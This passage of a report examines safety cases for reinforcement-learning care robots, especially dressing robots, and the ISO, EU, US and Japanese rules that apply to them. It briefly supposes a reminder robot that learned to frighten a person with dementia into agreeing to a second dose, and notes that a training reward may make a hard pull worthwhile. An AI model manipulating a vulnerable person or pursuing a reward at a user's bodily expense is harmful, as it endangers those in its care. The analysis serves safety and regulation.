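Imrie and colleagues say the simulator captures the vehicle's world perfectly, which is possible only because the vehicle never operates outside the simulator. They planned to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation, but they appear not to have published a result yet. According to their paper, an earlier project applied three AMLAS stages to a physical laboratory car that used reinforcement learning, but only after the learned component had been built.

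Related work in other fields includes *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers vision-language-action models that drive cars. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the transfer from simulation to hardware as an open problem for a robot that would grasp debris in space.

### Finding the hazards of a care robot

A safety case can only cover hazards that someone has thought of. CHIRON, a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling, is an example of how researchers look for hazards in care. It is meant to give frail older adults physical and cognitive help at home. Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the charity Designability developed it, and the University of York's safety programme used it as a demonstrator.

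According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the team held workshops with care providers and interviewed occupational therapists. It derived safety requirements from these and from a survey of hazards in the robot's surroundings. It also built early machine-learning models that recognise the stages of standing up from a chair and the different patterns of two people. The university mentions neither reinforcement learning nor a finished safety case.

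Members of the same group analysed a dressing robot in more detail in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021). They went through the robot's program step by step, asking what would happen if each action were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong, and found 105 hazards from robot errors. For user errors they used STPA, a method that looks for dangerous interactions even when every part is working properly, and found another 41 hazards. Serious hazards included the person losing their balance or getting tangled in the garment.

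Delgado Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that this list left out harm to pets and relatives who come within the robot's reach. They also warn that an emergency stop could hurt someone the robot is dressing or helping to balance.

Patients and clinicians can point out hazards that engineers overlook. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) involved both groups in describing how a robot would help during breast screening. The resulting requirements make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment or interpreting the robot correctly. Such requirements would be just as useful for someone with dementia, who may not understand a request to hold still.

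### A sleeve caught at the elbow

There appears to be no published AMLAS-RL safety case for a dressing robot, but one hazard is enough to show what such a case would involve. A person might lower their arm during dressing and catch the sleeve at the elbow. If the robot keeps pulling towards the shoulder while the arm moves away, it could strain a stiff joint or tear fragile skin.

This hazard is realistic. Lowering the arm caused the most difficulty in the trials by Hao and colleagues. *Do You Need a Hand?* (2023) also found that a single robot can get stuck at the elbow, and identified the elbow's angle as the crucial factor.

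The requirement could be that in at least 99% of such snags, the pull at the gripper never exceeds 15 newtons and falls below 5 newtons within two seconds. These numbers are invented, and a clinician would have to approve them for each group of users. A policy like that of Hao and colleagues can make about two decisions in two seconds.

The invented requirement is strict enough that an existing robot would have failed it. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* describes a robot that follows hand-written rules. It treats a pull of 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag and pauses only above 35. In one recorded snag, the force took 7.6 seconds to rise from 15 to 35 newtons. The robot then paused within 5 milliseconds, which would have been too late to meet the requirement. The two participants were healthy members of the research group. Without the snag rules,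 the force reached 40 to 60 newtons and they had to press the emergency stop.

The table applies the six stages to the invented requirement.

| Stage | What the developer would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the users, garments and room, and a force limit approved by a clinician | Nobody has measured safe limits for frail people |
| 2. Requirements | The limits of 15 newtons and two seconds | The force at the gripper does not show where it acts on the body |
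| 3. Data | Three plans that all include arms moving down inside narrow sleeves | Simulated cloth is unreliable around moving arms |
| 4. Learning | A record of the reward and of every version tested | The reward may make a hard pull worthwhile |
| 5. Verification | About 300 staged snags without a violation | Staged snags may differ from real ones |
| 6. Deployment | Supervised trials in homes, with a log of the seconds before each snag | A carer may free the sleeve before the robot has to respond |

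The training plan could follow an order that *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* proposes for nursing robots. The robot first imitates expert nurses, then learns from their corrections, and finally improves by reinforcement learning. The proposal is an untested concept, but it would start the robot with movements that nurses consider reasonable.

For verification, a separate team could use a mannequin with a motorised arm and its own force sensors. The team would vary the elbow angle, arm speed and garment without telling the developers which combinations it chose. By the statistical rule in the previous section, about 300 independent snags without a violation would support the 99% figure, at least for snags like those in the test.

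The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that those snags resemble the ones that happen to frail people. A cautious limit can partly compensate for the lack of measurements of frail shoulders, and a second sensor can check the force at the gripper. But a frightened person may twist, grab the sleeve or try to stand up, and a mannequin will do these things only if programmed to. In the simulator that Hao and colleagues used, which had moving arms, lowering the arm looked much easier than it was with real people.

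Developers could strengthen this link before any robot touches a frail person. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* reports 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who were imitating the stiff postures that can follow a stroke. The therapist pulled the sleeve with a hand-held device that measured force. With proper consent, carers could use a similar device while dressing people with dementia, to record how those people pull against a sleeve.

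### Gates between stages of contact

A safety case can also help decide when a robot may move on to riskier tasks. *Retired medical simulation manikins as a development platform for physically assistive robots* proposes turning old training mannequins into care robots in four stages. The robot starts with conversation and information, then gains more sensors, then guided physical contact, and finally active physical assistance. Between stages, an independent team uses measurable criteria to decide whether the robot may advance. A hospital can stop at whichever stage meets its needs.

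Gates like these would limit the harm from an early mistake, since a robot would have to pass the conversation stage before it touched anyone. But passing one gate is little evidence that a robot will pass the next, because a robot that talks sensibly may still pull too hard. So far, the project has demonstrated only the conversation stage, so its gates for physical contact remain untested.

The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a robot in care tasks. A program that followed a fixed structure completed 72.9% of them. When attempts also had to pass a safety check, its score ranged from 35.0% with the strictest threshold to 72.1% with the most lenient. π0.5, the vision-language-action model used in some of the E²-CARE experiments, scored 0% at every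 threshold.

The three methods ranked in the same order throughout, so the check was a reliable way to compare them. It could not show whether the best one was safe enough, because the benchmark's main threshold was a cautious choice and not precisely calibrated. If a developer needed a score of 50% to pass a gate, whether the method passed would depend on the choice of threshold.

### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

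Critics object that the people who write a safety case are arguing for a conclusion they already want. The developer needs to show that the robot is safe in order to sell it, so its engineers may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the theory behind STPA, has argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for decades. People could make the same assumption about a care robot that has helped people dress a few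 thousand times without incident.

Supporters reply that independent challenge can correct this bias, and the delivery vehicle is a small example. Similarly, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues had one researcher identify the hazards and another examine the shortcomings of the analysis. For a care robot, the challengers should include carers and clinicians, who are more likely than engineers to ask what happens if the person panics.

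Independence is hard to maintain once the robot has failed a test. The vehicle's developers now know that the verification team tests starts near the obstacle, so they could train for those starts and neglect other dangers. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A vehicle with a true success rate of 57% has about a 19% chance of reaching 60% in 250 trials. If the developers submitted five equally poor versions, at least one would have about a 64% chance of passing. The verification team therefore needs new tests for each version, and the safety case should list every failed attempt.

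An independent team may also share the developer's mistakes. In AMLAS-RL, both teams work from the same safety requirements, so neither is likely to notice if a force limit is too high for the person being dressed. Someone outside the project, preferably with experience of treating frail people, has to question the requirements.

The other part of the reply is that monitoring the robot in use can show that a safety argument is wrong. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of healthcare robots, calls for safety cases that include continuing monitoring. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes one way to build this into the robot. The method models dressing as a series of steps with uncertain outcomes and derives formulas for the safety requirements in advance. During dressing, the system puts current values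 into these formulas and adjusts the robot's decisions. If snags became more common as someone's arm stiffened, such a system could detect that the original estimate no longer held.

Monitoring cannot prevent the first injury, and it corrects the argument only if the developer is willing to accept evidence against it. The safety case should therefore state before release which findings would invalidate it, such as a pull above 15 newtons in more than one snag in 100. An independent body should have the power to stop the robots if such findings occur, because the people who wrote the argument will find it easier to explain them away.

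## What a seller must show: ISO 13482 and European law

A company that wants to sell a dressing robot in Europe has to assess the robot's risks, keep a technical file showing how it meets the legal requirements, and declare that it does. The company doesn't have to produce a document called a safety case. Most companies use a standard to do this work, and the closest one for care robots is ISO 13482. The main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. ISO 13482 is older than the kind of learned policy described here, but the Regulation has a few rules for machines that learn.

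### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) lists three types of personal care robot. A mobile servant robot moves around to do tasks such as fetching, so Stretch 4 and NEO would belong here. A physical assistant robot, such as a powered exoskeleton, adds to the user's strength, and a person carrier robot transports someone. A fixed robot arm that pulls sleeves onto a person fits none of these types well, although the standard also covers other robotic devices used in personal care.

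The standard divides safety measures into inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. European machinery law requires manufacturers to use them in that order. Stretch's weak arm is an example of safe design, while the stronger NEO depends more on protective measures such as force limits. Information comes last because it works only if people read it, remember it and act on it, and a person with dementia may do none of these.

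A gentle learned policy has no obvious place in this order. It makes injury less likely, but the next round of training could make the policy less gentle, even if the hardware stays the same.

ISO also warned in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognised limits existed for pain or injury from impacts. The limits for industrial robots, published in 2016, did not fill this gap for frail people.

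### How reliable a safety function has to be

A safety function, such as a force stop or a speed limit, is meant to reduce a risk. Robot standards usually grade the reliability of these functions by the performance levels in ISO 13849, which run from *a* to *e*. Each level sets a maximum average rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that would stop the function from working when someone needs it. The last column shows how long one robot would have to run without such a failure to demonstrate the level with 95% confidence by testing alone.

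| Performance level | Highest rate of dangerous failures | Testing needed by one robot |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours | 3 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| c | 1 in 333,000 hours | 110 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |

Engineers avoid these long tests by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of the parts and how the parts back each other up. Two independent force sensors, for example, rarely fail at the same moment. The calculation doesn't work for a neural network, which has no parts with known failure rates. If a dressing policy mistakes a fold of cloth for an elbow, the error comes from its training rather than a broken part, and it will recur every time that fold appears.

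The level a function needs depends on how bad the injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. A factory worker can often step back from a slow robot, but someone the robot is dressing, with one arm in a sleeve, cannot. A developer who assumes that the user has a healthy adult's reflexes could therefore choose too low a level.

### The revision for service robots

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with a standard for service robots in general. *ISO/PWI 13482*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, explains that people had little experience of such robots in real use in 2014, so the first edition didn't cover the hazards of particular types well enough.

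The enquiry draft by ISO (2024) covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots, so it applies more clearly to a fixed dressing arm. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, but removes those on person carriers and explicitly sets no requirements for transporting people. It might therefore offer little guidance on a robot that carries someone from bed to wheelchair, like the one built by Miller and colleagues.

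ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. As of early December 2026, ISO still lists it as a draft in the approval phase, and there is no sign that it has been published. The 2014 edition therefore remains current. A separate standard with safety requirements common to industrial and service robots was still a working draft in April 2026, according to ISO.

The 2024 draft has a clause of about one page on "autonomous decisions and actions", with headings for safe design, safeguards, information and verification. None of the draft's headings mentions machine learning, training data or updates to a learned policy. A developer can apply the clause to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but would have to work out alone how many trials to run and on whom.

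IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism of the revision from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. Lee says it covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The criticism about enforcement applies to most standards, which become binding only through laws and contracts. The criticism about testing is more serious, although the 2024 draft does include some test methods, such as an example for braking distance, which is much easier to measure than whether a robot hurts a stiff shoulder.

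Another weakness is the standard's reliance on manufacturers' experience. BSI says in its notice that it will draw on what manufacturers have learned from certifying their robots and reflect the limits of the market for robot parts. The notice does not mention older people or their carers, who know best how someone reacts when a sleeve sticks.

According to a footnote in the draft, developers should consider whether the figures in certain older standards suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of these standards covers how fast people approach machinery and is the source of the approach speed of 1.6 metres per second assumed in SARA shield.

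### Which European law applies

Suppose a company starts selling a robot like Hao and colleagues' in Germany in February 2027. The robot would count as machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, fitted with a drive system. The original laboratory robot could have been exempt, because the Regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

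It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A company might argue that a humanoid sold for laundry and dishes is a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. That argument would be weak for a robot that dresses people. If the argument succeeded for the humanoid, the EU's general rules on consumer products could still apply to risks that the electrical and radio rules do not cover. The general rules list a product's learning functions among the factors to consider in judging its safety.

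### A jumper or a frozen shoulder

Different rules apply if the robot is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, that depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives the product. Medical purposes include treating or alleviating a disease, injury or disability, and compensating for an injury or disability.

A robot that helps a tired person put on a jumper has no medical purpose. If the company sells the same robot to treat a frozen shoulder by moving it a little further each day, the robot is a medical device. It then needs a clinical evaluation, which assesses evidence from patients or from closely similar devices. For most powered devices that treat people, the evidence must also be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude medical devices, so the company would need other standards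 too.

The words "compensating for a disability" make it less clear which care robots are medical devices. Manufacturers commonly sell wheelchairs and patient hoists as medical devices, so a robot that lifts people out of bed may well be one. A dressing robot advertised to people with an arm paralysed by a stroke is closer to being a medical device than one advertised to anybody who finds dressing tiring.

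It is reasonable to demand more evidence for treatments, because patients may give up another treatment that works. But the danger to a person's shoulder depends on how the robot pulls and how frail the shoulder is. Two robots with the same policy could pull equally hard on the same person, yet only the one sold as a treatment would need a clinical evaluation.

The Machinery Regulation has a chapter on lifting people, written with platforms and lifts in mind. As a general rule, the person being carried should be able to control the movement, usually with a control that works only while they hold it. A person with weak hands or dementia may be unable to use such a control, so a robot that lifted people by following a learned policy would need another way to protect such a person.

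### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot that learns

The Regulation has several requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and for changes during a learning phase. The table shows how they apply to the dressing robot.

| Requirement | Meaning for the dressing robot |
|---|---|
| Assess hazards that are foreseeable from the machine's intended evolution | Consider before sale how hard the robot might learn to pull |
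| Prevent changes to settings or rules, including during learning, that could be dangerous | Learning must not raise the force at which the robot stops |
| Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | The arm must not reach for the person's face |
| Make it possible to correct the machine at all times | Someone must be able to correct a fault that the robot has learned |
| Record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year | Log what made the force stop act |
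| Log the versions of safety software for five years | Show which force-stop program was running |

These rules are useful, especially the second, which would stop a robot from loosening its own limits for a frail person after learning from stronger people. But the two record-keeping duties apply only to safety software. If the company classes the dressing policy as ordinary software, these duties do not require it to record which version of the policy made the robot pull the sleeve, or why.

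Other requirements apply whether or not the robot learns. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. This suits care, where a dressing robot may need to release the garment and a humanoid may need to sit down. A loss of power or network connection must not create a hazard. The machine must also be stable enough not to fall over, which would be hard for a two-legged robot.

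The Regulation also requires discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to be minimised, but this duty protects only the "operator", defined as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A person who tells the robot to start dressing them is arguably an operator. If a carer starts the robot and the person being dressed has dementia, that person may be only an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone. A separate requirement, on moving parts, covers psychological stress caused by interacting with the machine and isn't limited to operators.

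If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This rule avoids banning every imperfect machine. It also means a company could sell a dressing robot even though nobody has measured how much force an 85-year-old's shoulder can take, if the company could show that it had reduced the risk as far as the state of the art allows.

### When an outside body has to check the software

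For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies. The European Union requires an independent check for a short list of products, including machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". If such a system is built into a machine, the required check covers only that system.

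Much therefore depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, describes considerable debate about the term and argues that it covers more than many engineers would assume. A narrow reading covers only robots that keep changing after sale, while a broad one covers any behaviour that came from training, even if the developer has since frozen the policy. The narrow reading would exempt a frozen network that controls when the robot stops, although freezing a network does not make its mistakes less dangerous.

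The other condition is that the learned system ensures a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A policy that moves a sleeve up an arm appears to fall outside this definition. A conventional force stop is a safety function, but it does not learn. A company that combines the two can probably sell the robot without any outside body examining either.

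The company could improve the robot by adding a network that recognises when a person is pulling away in fear and then stops the arm. This network would reduce a risk, and its failure would increase that risk, so it would probably need the independent check. Adding the learned safeguard would therefore mean more work for the company than leaving it out. The check has a purpose, because a carer who trusts the safeguard might leave the room. But the extra work could discourage companies from addressing the harms that a force stop misses.

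In one form of independent check, a notified body examines the technical file and a specimen of the machine, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer must report any later change that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. A safety network that learned continuously would be almost impossible to certify this way, so it is easier to comply by updating the network in tested batches.

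If the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, that learning is also unlikely to count as a "substantial modification" of the machine, because the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The original risk assessment therefore has to cover everything the robot may learn, and a company has little reason to describe that range narrowly.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

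The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an independent check.

The original AI Act could have made a robot's manufacturer comply with two overlapping sets of rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this in July 2026. The Machinery Regulation alone will set the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an account by a German occupational safety body. The Commission still has to write these requirements. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which they must apply.

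That is also the new date for high-risk AI in other products, probably including a robot sold as a medical device. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and migration, the date is 2 December 2027. The EU's reasons for the delay include late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that check compliance. A dressing robot sold in February 2027 would be on the market for about 18 months before the AI requirements for machinery applied.

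The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. The provider decides the system's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify. A company could describe its dressing policy as user assistance and keep it out of the high-risk category, even though the policy decides how the robot pulls on someone's arm. The Machinery Regulation's definition depends more on what happens if the function fails. The Commission's new rules could align the two definitions, preferably by following the Machinery Regulation.

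A care robot can also be high-risk if it infers emotions from a person's face or voice, which the AI Act lists among the stand-alone high-risk uses. The Act's explanatory text excludes physical states such as pain. A seller may therefore have high-risk duties for a robot that stops when someone looks frightened, but may not for one that stops only when someone looks hurt.

Some of the Act's bans already apply. One covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age or disability, with the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. If a reminder robot learned to frighten a person with dementia into saying yes, and they took a second dose as a result, its provider could not defend itself simply by showing that nobody intended this.

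### Liability for what a robot learns after sale

If the robot injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive allows them to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product.

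The Directive requires a court judging whether a product is defective to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but not if it came from software or updates under their control. A company that trains its robots on shared experience and sends them a policy that makes them rougher would therefore remain responsible for it.

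The Directive treats safety functions and other software alike, unlike the machinery rules. If the robot tears a person's shoulder tendon, the company can be liable whether the dressing policy or the force stop was at fault. It therefore has a financial reason to test the policy even where no safety rule requires it.

Liability works less well for harms that are small or hard to prove. Compensation covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not ordinary fear or humiliation. A person with dementia may not remember how a bruise appeared. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. But the Machinery Regulation requires the safety data to be kept for only one year, and only to show authorities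 that the machine complies. An injured person generally has three years to sue, so the data may be gone before a claim is filed.

Manufacturers can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded this defence. This would be difficult to argue for a sleeve caught on a lowered arm, since Hao and colleagues reported that failure, but easier for a rare fault that no test had found.

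### The United States and Japan

The United States also separates medical robots from consumer products, mainly by intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot sold to treat a condition, while a robot sold to help someone put on a jumper is usually a consumer product. Such a product needs no approval before sale, but its manufacturer must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American standard for using mobile robots in manufacturing, but that standard does not cover care at home.

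The FDA lets a medical device manufacturer submit a plan that describes which changes it intends to make to its AI, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. European machinery law could do the same for dressing robots, so that a robot's learned policy could improve in batches, with the tests fixed in advance.

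Japan adopted ISO 13482 early and has used it to certify care products. In 2014 Panasonic obtained a certificate for Resyone, a bed with one half that becomes a wheelchair. Another Japanese company, Cyberdyne, has sold versions of its HAL exoskeleton both for general support and as an approved medical treatment, so one design can fall on both sides of the boundary between care robots and medical devices. Neither product uses reinforcement learning. Their movements are well defined, which made them much easier to certify than a policy that controls how a robot pulls a sleeve.

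### Harms that a force limit does not catch

Under European law, the seller of a dressing robot must show that the whole robot meets the safety requirements, but does not have to prove separately that its policy is safe. The Machinery Regulation sets no maximum injury rate and no minimum number of trials. The technical file must include test results and, if sensor data control safety-related operations, a description of how the company developed and tested the system. An authority can also ask for the source code of safety-related software. For a neural network, that code would show how the robot multiplies its weights but would not explain why it makes a particular movement, such as turning at the elbow.

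The easiest solution for a company is to use conventional safety functions that do not involve learning. The company can then show how reliable a force stop is and reuse the results when the policy changes.

But this solution is only as good as the list of harms that the conventional functions can prevent.

| Harm | Conventional safeguard | What still depends on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A hard pull on a caught sleeve | Force stop | How often the sleeve catches |
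| A slow twist of a stiff shoulder | Limit on joint position, if the robot can locate the elbow | Turning at the right moment |
| Dressing someone who is refusing | Stop button, if the person can use it | Noticing the refusal |
| A sleeve left half on | Automatic release and a call for help | Finishing the task |
| Bringing the wrong tablets | Code on the box that the robot has to scan | Choosing the right box, if there is no code |

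The force stop works well against the first harm but does little about the second and third. In those cases the policy is reducing the risk, however the company describes it. A better rule would be to identify which measure controls each hazard in the risk assessment. If the only measure is the robot's learned behaviour, the policy is ensuring a safety function and an independent body should examine it. The Machinery Regulation's definition is arguably already wide enough to cover this.

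Companies could object that almost every learned care robot would then need an independent check, although notified bodies have no agreed method for judging a learned policy. The checks would be slow and expensive, and some people would wait longer for help they need. These are serious drawbacks, but regulators could limit them by starting with robots that touch people who may be unable to object or get away. For a reminder robot that stays out of reach, the company's own assessment may be enough.

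The Regulation also offers a starting point for the method. A manufacturer that adapts each machine to an individual user must give the notified body specimen machines that represent the range of users. For a dressing robot, these could include versions set up for people who have a stiff shoulder, have a tremor or pull away, each with test results from people or mannequins like the intended users.
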